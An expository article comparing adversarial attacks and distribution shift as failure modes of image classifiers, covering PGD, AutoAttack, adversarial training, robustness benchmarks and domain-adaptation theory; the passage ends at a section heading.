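# Adversarial manipulation and distribution shift: two ways narrow AI systems fail, compared

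## What the two failures are and how they are measured

A narrow AI system is trained for one task, such as classifying images, playing Go or detecting malware. It can do very well on data that resembles its training data and still fail in two situations. In the first, an attacker alters an input so that the system errs, although the correct answer has not changed. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the second, the data changes without an attack, as when the system receives photographs from a new source or scans from a new hospital. This difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift.

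ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fails under both distribution shift and adversarial manipulation. It assigns each image one label from a fixed list, the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which is the field's standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. To measure the effect of distribution shift, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered new photographs from the same website by the same procedure, and accuracy fell to 63.3%. To measure the effect of adversarial manipulation, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness (Python Library)*, altered the original test photographs. They changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale, which people hardly notice, and accuracy fell to 0.04%.

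The 63.3% is an average over whatever photographs turned up, while the 0.04% is the result of a search for the most damaging change to each photograph, so the gap between them doesn't show that attacks are the worse failure. Comparing the two failures properly means asking whether they have the same cause, whether a remedy for one helps with the other, and which is harder to fix.

### Distribution shift and the features behind it

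Training examples come from the training distribution, P, which determines how often each kind of input appears and with which label. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts come from P. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test part.

Many different decision rules can achieve the same high clean accuracy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

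Shape in this example is a core feature, which means it determines the correct label wherever someone uses the system. Location is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Spurious features are common in real data. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe the language model BERT, which beat chance on a test of argument comprehension largely by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed those cues from the test, its performance fell to chance.

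A third kind of property, the non-robust feature, matters for attacks. It predicts the label, but a small change to the input can reverse it. In images, non-robust features are often fine patterns that people cannot see. A spurious feature causes errors when the classifier's surroundings change, whereas a non-robust feature causes errors when somebody tampers with the input and may still predict the label well in photographs from a new source. Whether the two failures have a common cause therefore depends mostly on how far the two kinds of feature overlap. One proposal, the surface-statistics hypothesis, traces both failures to low-level regularities such as texture.

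Shifts themselves differ in how they come about:

- A corruption is synthetic. Someone degrades the inputs with noise, blur or artificial fog, without aiming at any particular model.
- A natural shift consists of unmodified real data from somewhere else, such as another camera or another hospital.
- In a broken link, a spurious feature stops going with the label, as when the cow moves to the beach.

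The last of these can happen within either of the others. Photographs from a new source may well show familiar objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

Even a slight natural shift can lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues tried hard to avoid any shift when they built a new test set for ImageNet. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing service ImageNet's makers had used, kept to a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones under the original instructions. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of the networks they tried. Chance does not explain the drop, since a test on 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one point. A decade of tuning models on the old test set probably does not explain it either, because the newest models would then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones.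 That leaves a systematic difference between the two sets, much of which seems to come from how the workers' choices were used. On a version of the new set with easier photographs, ResNet-50 scored 72.7%.

### What the attacker may do

Work on deceiving spam filters goes back at least to 2004. Interest in adversarial examples for neural networks grew rapidly after two 2013 papers, one by Biggio and colleagues and the other, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group found tiny changes to images that made a leading classifier mislabel them after it had labelled the originals correctly. The two versions typically look identical to a person.

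A claim that a system resists attack means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and what changes to the input are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. For example, a malware writer wants the detector to label the malware harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious.

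Attacks are mainly divided by the attacker's knowledge into white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. The attacker may also build a substitute model and attack that, because an altered input that fools the substitute often fools the real target too. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

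A perturbation budget, ε, usually caps the size of the allowed change, and a norm measures that size as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, it uses 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Researchers chose these values so that the correct label should stay the same.

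*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that this has little to do with real attackers. It defines an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and points out that few attackers need their changes to be invisible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. A malware writer can change the file in any way that keeps it working.

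Carlini and colleagues accept that small-change threat models are narrow, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one. That seems right, and it makes the norm-bounded test far more informative when a model fails than when it passes. The narrowness also limits how far the results apply beyond images. Distribution shift is defined the same way for photographs, text and program files, but a budget of 4/255 has no meaning for a program file or a position in Go, where the allowed changes in the threat model have to be defined in some other way.

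### An average and a maximum

The classifier is f, an input is x, and the input's correct label is y. The loss L(f(x), y) grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Q is the distribution the system meets in use. The two failures then correspond to two quantities.

Expected loss under distribution shift:

𝔼 [ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

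Expected loss under attack:

𝔼 [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from P

𝔼 means the average over the draws. With the 0-or-1 loss, the first quantity is the error rate on the new data, and the second is one minus the robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget.

Both formulas average over inputs, but the second has a maximum inside the average, so the worst change to each input matters even if it is rare. Suppose a classifier errs on one in a billion of the possible changes to a certain photograph. Random changes would almost never cause an error, but an attacker who can find the bad change can cause one. Random testing would probably miss the problem, since Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting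 a failure that rare.

The first quantity is also easier to measure than the second. A few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples from Q give a decent estimate of it. Computing the second, robust accuracy, exactly is intractable in general. For norm-bounded changes, Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack the model and count the inputs it still gets right. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so this count gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often very loose. A weak attack therefore leads researchers to overestimate robust accuracy, while a poor sample from Q can make the estimate of the first quantity too high or too low.

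A fixed attack is a distribution shift, since altered photographs are also unlike the training data. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure which ignores the defender's model produces inputs from some definite distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. But if the attack is computed from the model's own parameters, there is no fixed Q to learn, because when the defender retrains, the attacker runs the computation again on the new model and gets different inputs. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial attacks as a test on worst-case shifted data specific to one model.

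### How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial example

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as both a test and a training tool. Developers train a network by computing how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusting the parameters slightly to lower it. PGD keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

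The attack starts from the original image, usually after adding a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget it then moves every value by a small step α in the harmful direction. If a value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attack sets it back to the edge of the allowed range; this is the projection. Then it computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. In symbols, one step is

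x(next) = Π [ x(now) + α · sign(∇L) ]

where Π is the projection and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step of size ε and stops.

This climb may not end at the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

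*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses that make the standard gradient-based attack less reliable as a test of robustness. First, the results depend heavily on the step size the tester chooses. Second, when a network assigns nearly all its probability to one label, the gradient of the usual training loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. In one defended CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient vanished in this way. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but made the same attack far more effective, which showed that the model had looked robust because of rounding error.

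Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

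AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness to adversarial manipulation, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses it to compare defended models with ordinary ones. Its inventors proposed it only as a minimal test, and a tailored attack can lower a model's accuracy further. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard, as of April 2026, keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of defence, including classifiers that behave randomly, because no standard attack tests them reliably. AutoAttack is also slow. Croce and colleagues needed between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor for each of four models, while a test on shifted photographs takes a single pass through the images.

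### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

min over θ of 𝔼 [ L(f(x), y) ]

Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximum inside:

min over θ of 𝔼 [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

At every training step, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then updates its parameters using the altered images and their correct labels. The developer has to generate new altered images each time because the last update may have fixed old weak points and created new ones.

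Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against changes of up to 4/255. It keeps 33.58% accuracy under attacks of that size, compared with 0.04% for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs is lower, at 62.42% compared with 76.13%. Larger attacks reduce its accuracy to 13.13% at 8/255 and 1.53% at 16/255.

A developer can train in this way because the threat model specifies in advance every change the attacker may make. Under distribution shift, the changes are not specified in advance, because Q is the distribution of whatever inputs the system receives in use, and the developer usually has no sample of it at training time.

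### The standard test sets

Most of the evidence on both failures comes from a few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which is small enough for almost any laboratory to experiment with. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image, and its usual test set contains 50,000 photographs.

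The other collections test ImageNet classifiers under shift. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, from noise and blur to simulated weather, at five levels of severity. ImageNetV2 contains the 10,000 new photographs from the replication by Recht and colleagues. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, which removes many of the correlations a classifier may have learned. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

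Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran 55 models on these sets. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 75.9% on ImageNet, 63.3% on ImageNetV2, 17.9% on ObjectNet and 0.1% on ImageNet-A. A larger network with more training data had the best scores on the hard sets, 31.6% on ObjectNet and 61.0% on ImageNet-A. That network also had higher clean accuracy. Because models with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on shifted data, comparisons often use effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

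ImageNet-A has features of both failures. Its photographs are unmodified, so it is a natural shift. But they were selected from a larger pool because they defeat ResNet-50, much as an attacker searches the changes within a budget for one that causes an error. ResNet-50's 0.1% accuracy is therefore close to a worst case for that pool and reveals little about how the network would perform on a new photograph from an ordinary source.

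## What mathematics says about their connection and their difficulty

### Two classifiers with one failure each

A classifier can be easy to attack yet unaffected by a given distribution shift, or hard to attack yet affected by the shift. Two invented classifiers show this with simple arithmetic. Each must predict a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Classifier A adds up 10,000 weak features and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Each feature equals 0.05 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single feature has the right sign only 52% of the time. For inputs labelled +1, however, the total has a mean of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 1 = 100. A errs only when the noise pulls the total below zero, more than five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs.

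An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.1 can lower every feature of an input labelled +1 by that amount. This reduces the total by 1,000 and moves its mean from 500 to −500, so A is right on only about one in 3.5 million such inputs. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each feature independently goes up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the changes largely cancel and add noise with a standard deviation of only 10 to the total. The error rate rises from one in 3.5 million to about one in 3.1 million.

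Classifier B uses a single background feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the training data. The same attacker can turn a 1 into 0.9 but cannot change its sign, so B stays 95% accurate under attack. Where the background is unrelated to the label, B is right half the time. Classifier A does not use the background, so its accuracy there is unchanged, provided the weak features keep their relation to the label.

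Training rewards both classifiers for using whatever predicts the label in the training data, but each has only one of the failures. A relies on non-robust features that predict the label everywhere, while B relies on a spurious feature too large for this attacker to flip. A real network with both failures may therefore be using features that are both non-robust and spurious, or some features of each kind.

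The example adapts a data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), in which the learner has both kinds of feature. To be more accurate than the single strong feature allows, the learner has to use the weak ones, and an attacker whose budget is at least twice their average size can make them favour the wrong label. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict, and training against such an attacker shifts a learner from A's features towards B's.

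Two objections limit what follows for real images. First, after the attack, A's weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so the correct label may have changed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) does not count such inputs as proper adversarial examples, for a similar reason. Second, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard test sets and found no very close pairs. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on those sets, and the paper concludes that the trade-off on image tasks is "not intrinsic". The two-classifier example proves that the two failures can occur separately, but experiments are needed to determine how far they do so in trained networks.

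### An attack as the worst nearby shift

Both failures fit into one mathematical framework. Moving every input in the training distribution P by at most ε, without changing its label, produces a new distribution. The set of all distributions that can be produced this way is the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Most versions use some kind of average of the distances moved, while the ∞ version uses the maximum.

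Robust accuracy within ε equals accuracy on the worst distribution in this ball. When an attacker moves each input to its most damaging neighbour, the moved inputs form a distribution in the ball, so the worst distribution is at least as bad as the attack. Conversely, every distribution in the ball comes from moving inputs by at most ε, and no such move does more harm than the attacker's. Khim and Loh (2018) state this equality in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*. Pydi and Jog (2022) work out the conditions for it in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*; these mostly concern whether the probabilities involved are well defined.

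The equality means that a classifier's error on any distribution inside the ball cannot exceed its error under attack, so robustness to attack also guarantees robustness to shifts within the ball. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this against an attacker who has slightly altered the training data. The original data lie within ε of the altered data, so adversarial training on the altered set also limits the error on the original.

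Natural shifts, however, usually lie outside the ball. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture evenly by a tenth of the brightness scale changes all 3,072 of its values by 0.1. The ℓ2 length of this change is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, which is 11 times the usual budget of 0.5. Replacing the grass behind a cow with sand changes far more. Even if only a small group of inputs moves further than ε, the whole distribution falls outside the ball. But natural shifts are not chosen to be the worst of their size. Robust accuracy thus covers every small shift, including ones that would never occur by chance, and implies nothing about most of the large shifts that do occur.

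A more forgiving distance gives a partial bridge. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) contrasts an attacker who alters each input within a fixed budget with one who shifts the whole test distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance. If the limit applies to the average journey, some inputs may move a long way as long as others stay put. For shifts of that kind, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a bound:

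error on the new data ≤ error under attack with budget R + μ/R

Here μ is the distance between the two distributions, and R can be any distance. The second term appears because, if inputs move by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of them can move farther than R.

For classifier B the bound holds but is of little use. When the background stops matching the label, the share of mismatches rises from 5% to 50%, so 45% of the inputs must switch their background between 1 and −1. Each switch is a distance of 2, so the average move over all inputs is 0.9. B's error stays at 5% under any attack with a budget below 1, so with R just under 1 the bound on its error after the shift is about 95%, while the actual error is 50%. With R = 0.1, the budget in the example, the bound exceeds 900% and rules out nothing. Robustness to attack gives a useful guarantee against a shift only when the average move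 is small compared with the budget.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The closest link that mathematics has found between attacks and an undirected shift concerns random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Take an input it labels correctly and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many values the input has. If the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error must lie at distance

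d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away.

In three dimensions, the nearest error, 0.23 away, is slightly farther from the original than a typical noisy copy, which is about σ√3 ≈ 0.17 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is still 0.23 away, but a typical noisy copy is σ√3,072 ≈ 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A 1% error rate in heavy, visible noise therefore comes with an error so close to the original that a person would hardly see the difference.

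Classifier A works the same way. A typical input lies 500/√10,000 = 5 from the boundary. Changing all 10,000 features by 0.1 moves the input a distance of 10, whether an attacker chooses the sign of each change or the signs are random. The attacker's move goes straight toward the boundary and past it, while a random move typically changes the input's distance from the boundary by only about 0.1, or 2%.

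The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues measured how closely real networks follow it. They tested ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, networks trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

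For individual images, the distance to the nearest error can differ greatly from the prediction. The model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim at any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. The formula explains the general scale of adversarial examples better than it predicts how close the nearest error is to a given image.

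The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies whether or not the classifier's boundary is flat. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If noisy copies of an image fall into E with probability μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem permits, and every other shape brings them closer. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and nothing about the classifier. But it bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean photograph, so the claim that the clean photograph has an error nearby rests on the measurements.

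Ford and colleagues found five networks already close to this limit, so these networks could become more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. With σ = 0.6, the error rate in noise must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for a typical noisy image to be more than 5 units from the nearest error. For comparison, a network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with much milder noise (σ = 0.15) correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

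An earlier experiment found a similar limit for clean inputs, but only on artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD, restricted to the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

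"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies classifiers that distinguish points on two concentric spheres. It proves that if a classifier labels a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. For 99% accuracy and n = 500, this is about a tenth of the sphere's radius. The distance is small because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point.

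This theorem assumes that the data fill a sphere evenly, which is not true of photographs. The same group checked MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by constructing an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the images yet lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its test error did not force it to be that vulnerable. Adversarial examples are not inevitable on the spheres either. After training on 50 million points, a simpler network of a form suited to the task separated the spheres perfectly, leaving no errors to find. After training on one million points, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but the attack could still succeed.

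### From noise to other shifts

If errors in noise and vulnerability to attack go together, adversarial training should improve accuracy on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it did. They compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 network on corrupted test images, with these accuracies averaged over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ = 0.1) |
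|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and training on noise both helped greatly with noise and some kinds of blur, but both made performance worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the one trained on noise 19.4%. The overall average doesn't show these losses because the gains on noise and blur outweigh them.

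The link with noise also provides a simple check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that only hides the gradient from the attacker does not remove the model's errors, so noisy inputs still trigger them.

MNIST is an exception to this pattern. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but handled noise worse than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 78.2% against the ordinary network's 96.9% in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, and 27.5% against 81.4% when random pixels were turned black. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is black or white, and the network had apparently learned to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding cancels small changes to a pixel but not large ones. It also makes the decision boundary far from flat, so the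 formula no longer applies.

These results do not extend to natural shift because they rely on Gaussian noise spreading evenly over all directions, so that some of it always points towards the nearest error. A new background or scanner moves the data in a few particular directions, which may or may not lead towards an error. The noise formula holds exactly for classifier B, whose boundary lies at distance 1, so noise of σ = 0.43 on the background feature gives 1% errors. But the formula does not predict that B's accuracy falls to 50% where the background stops matching the label. The fog and contrast results show the same gap in trained networks, even though those are still synthetic corruptions of familiar photographs.

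A network's accuracy on corrupted images can depend on a shift that nobody intended. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of heavily noisy images correctly when the researchers added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% on the published version of the same test set, which was stored as compressed JPEG files. People find it hard to see any difference between the two versions.

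All of this supports a broader notion of robustness than resistance to small changes. If an attack is a worst-case distribution shift, a budget of 8/255 covers only one narrow family of shifts. A model that does well against that family may have exchanged one set of superficial correlations for another, as the losses in accuracy on fog and contrast suggest. As long as a model errs on ordinary shifted data, an attacker who is not limited to small pixel changes will have errors to find. By this argument, researchers should test models on many kinds of change, including natural ones. Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how every new defence performs on corrupted images.

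The recommendation seems right, but the mathematics doesn't fully support the diagnosis that often comes with it, that superficial correlations explain both failures. Classifier A's features stay predictive in every environment, so no test on naturally shifted data would reveal its weakness, and improving its performance on such data might not remove it.

### How much data robustness to attack requires

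Mathematics also bears on which failure is harder to fix. For attacks, the main result concerns the amount of training data needed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses data of the same form as classifier A's, with d features that each equal the label times a fixed mean plus Gaussian noise. The means have magnitude of about 1, and the noise can have a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^¼, so each feature can be weak when d is large. The learner has to estimate the means from labelled examples.

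A learner can reach 99% ordinary accuracy from a single example. It multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Almost every weight is badly off, but the errors average out over thousands of features.

Under attack they do not average out. An attacker who may change each feature by ε can lower a linear classifier's total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Noise in the weights makes that sum larger without making the classifier any better at its task. To be robust, the learner has to estimate the weights much more precisely, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that this takes a number of examples n that satisfies

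c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants, and ε is not too small but at most a quarter of the typical mean. The need for data therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. For CIFAR-10 that root is about 55, and for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 390. The unknown constants rule out reading these as predictions, but they give an idea of the scale.

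The lower limit on n applies to every learning method, including any neural network. In the proof, an attacker has the same training examples as the learner, estimates the class means from them, and subtracts the estimate from each new input. The two classes then look alike to anyone who has only those examples, so no classifier trained on them can do better on average than random guessing.

This attack uses one fixed change for each class and needs no access to the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower limit therefore also applies to a distribution shift that moves each class mean by up to ε in the worst direction, without anyone altering individual inputs. In this model, the extra data is needed to handle the worst case, whether it comes from an attack or a shift. A shift in an arbitrary direction would be far easier to withstand.

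The theorem assumes Gaussian data and a method that has to work for most possible values of the means. Real images may contain less noise, and a developer may build in prior knowledge that narrows the possibilities. In a second model from the same paper, every feature is either +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white picture. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST resembles this second model, and adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the data that a robust MNIST network needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

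Experiments fit the theory that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. In 2018, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of attacks on test images, while its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving after far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey of later work, reports that the size of the gap in data requirements depends on the data distribution, and describes many techniques for closing it. For mixtures of Gaussians, robust learning never needs fewer examples than ordinary learning, because an attack can weaken the signal that separates the classes but cannot reduce the noise.

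A tiny minority of possible changes may account for much of the extra data that robust learning needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that robust learning can require arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning. It then relaxes the goal, so that the classifier has to withstand most changes within the budget instead of all of them. For some families of classifiers, the number of examples needed then drops to the ordinary level, even when the share of permitted exceptions is arbitrarily small. Classifier A already meets the relaxed goal, since it withstands practically every pattern of changes of 0.1 except those that line up against it. An attacker will look for those exceptions, so the relaxed goal suits systems that face chance disturbances better than systems that face an opponent.

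### Why no theorem covers an unrestricted shift

For distribution shift, the basic result is a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a developer who has labelled data from the training distribution P and chooses a classifier from some fixed family H. For every classifier in the family,

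error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The middle term, ½ d(P, Q), measures how much the two distributions differ with respect to this family. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and the term is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Estimating it requires only unlabelled examples from both distributions. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. When λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so training on P cannot be expected to produce a good one for Q.

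The theorem assumes two possible labels and independent random examples from each distribution. Estimating the distance from samples also requires a family of limited complexity. The theorem does not assume that the inputs are images, that Q is close to P by any pixel-based measure, or that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

Bounding classifier B's error on Q shows what each term does. If H contains only B and its exact opposite, the two disagree on every input from both distributions, so the distance is zero. B's combined error is 5% + 50%, so λ is 55%, and the bound is 5% + 0 + 55% = 60%. Unlabelled data would not reveal the problem here, because the background is +1 half the time in both distributions. Adding classifier A to H reduces λ to nearly zero, because A is almost perfect on both distributions. But A and B disagree on 5% of inputs from P and 50% from Q, so the distance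 rises to 45%. The bound becomes 5% + 45% + 0 = 50%, which is B's true error on Q. Unlabelled data now reveals the problem, because counting disagreements between A and B requires no labels.

The developer needs both the distance and λ to be small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that neither is enough alone, even with any amount of unlabelled data from Q. This holds even under covariate shift, a popular assumption that each possible input keeps the same label in both places and only the frequency of inputs changes. For any learning method, there is a case in which it has at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the new inputs.

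One of their constructions uses numbered, evenly spaced points on a line. The training data consist of the odd points, all labelled 0, and the new data consist of the even points. The two sets lie so close together that a family of simple threshold rules can hardly distinguish them. No point belongs to both sets, so the covariate-shift assumption holds whatever labels the even points have. Those labels may all be 0 or all be 1, and nothing in the training data favours either. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

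They also examined a common remedy, which gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. They built two tasks in which the learner sees much the same data. Reweighting cut the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and raised it from almost nothing to 100% in the other. A developer without labels from Q could not tell which task they had. These are worst cases, and real shifts are often milder, but a guarantee requires knowledge of how the new environment relates to the old one.

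The two problems are therefore hard in different ways. For adversarial manipulation, a threat model fixes the goal before training. Pydi and Jog note that perfect robust accuracy is possible only where the classes lie at least 2ε apart. Even then, finding a classifier that achieves it may take far more data than ordinary learning. For an unrestricted distribution shift, no amount of training data from P determines how the system will behave on Q.

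A few labelled examples from Q help repair the failure. Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2009 how to weight them against many from P. In sentiment classification of product-review-style text, an intermediate weighting beat both using either source alone and counting all examples equally. Their analysis applies equally to spam filters, medical scans and photographs. The noise formula and the Wasserstein ball, like pixel budgets, apply only where there is a meaningful distance between inputs.

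## Experiments on the features that networks learn

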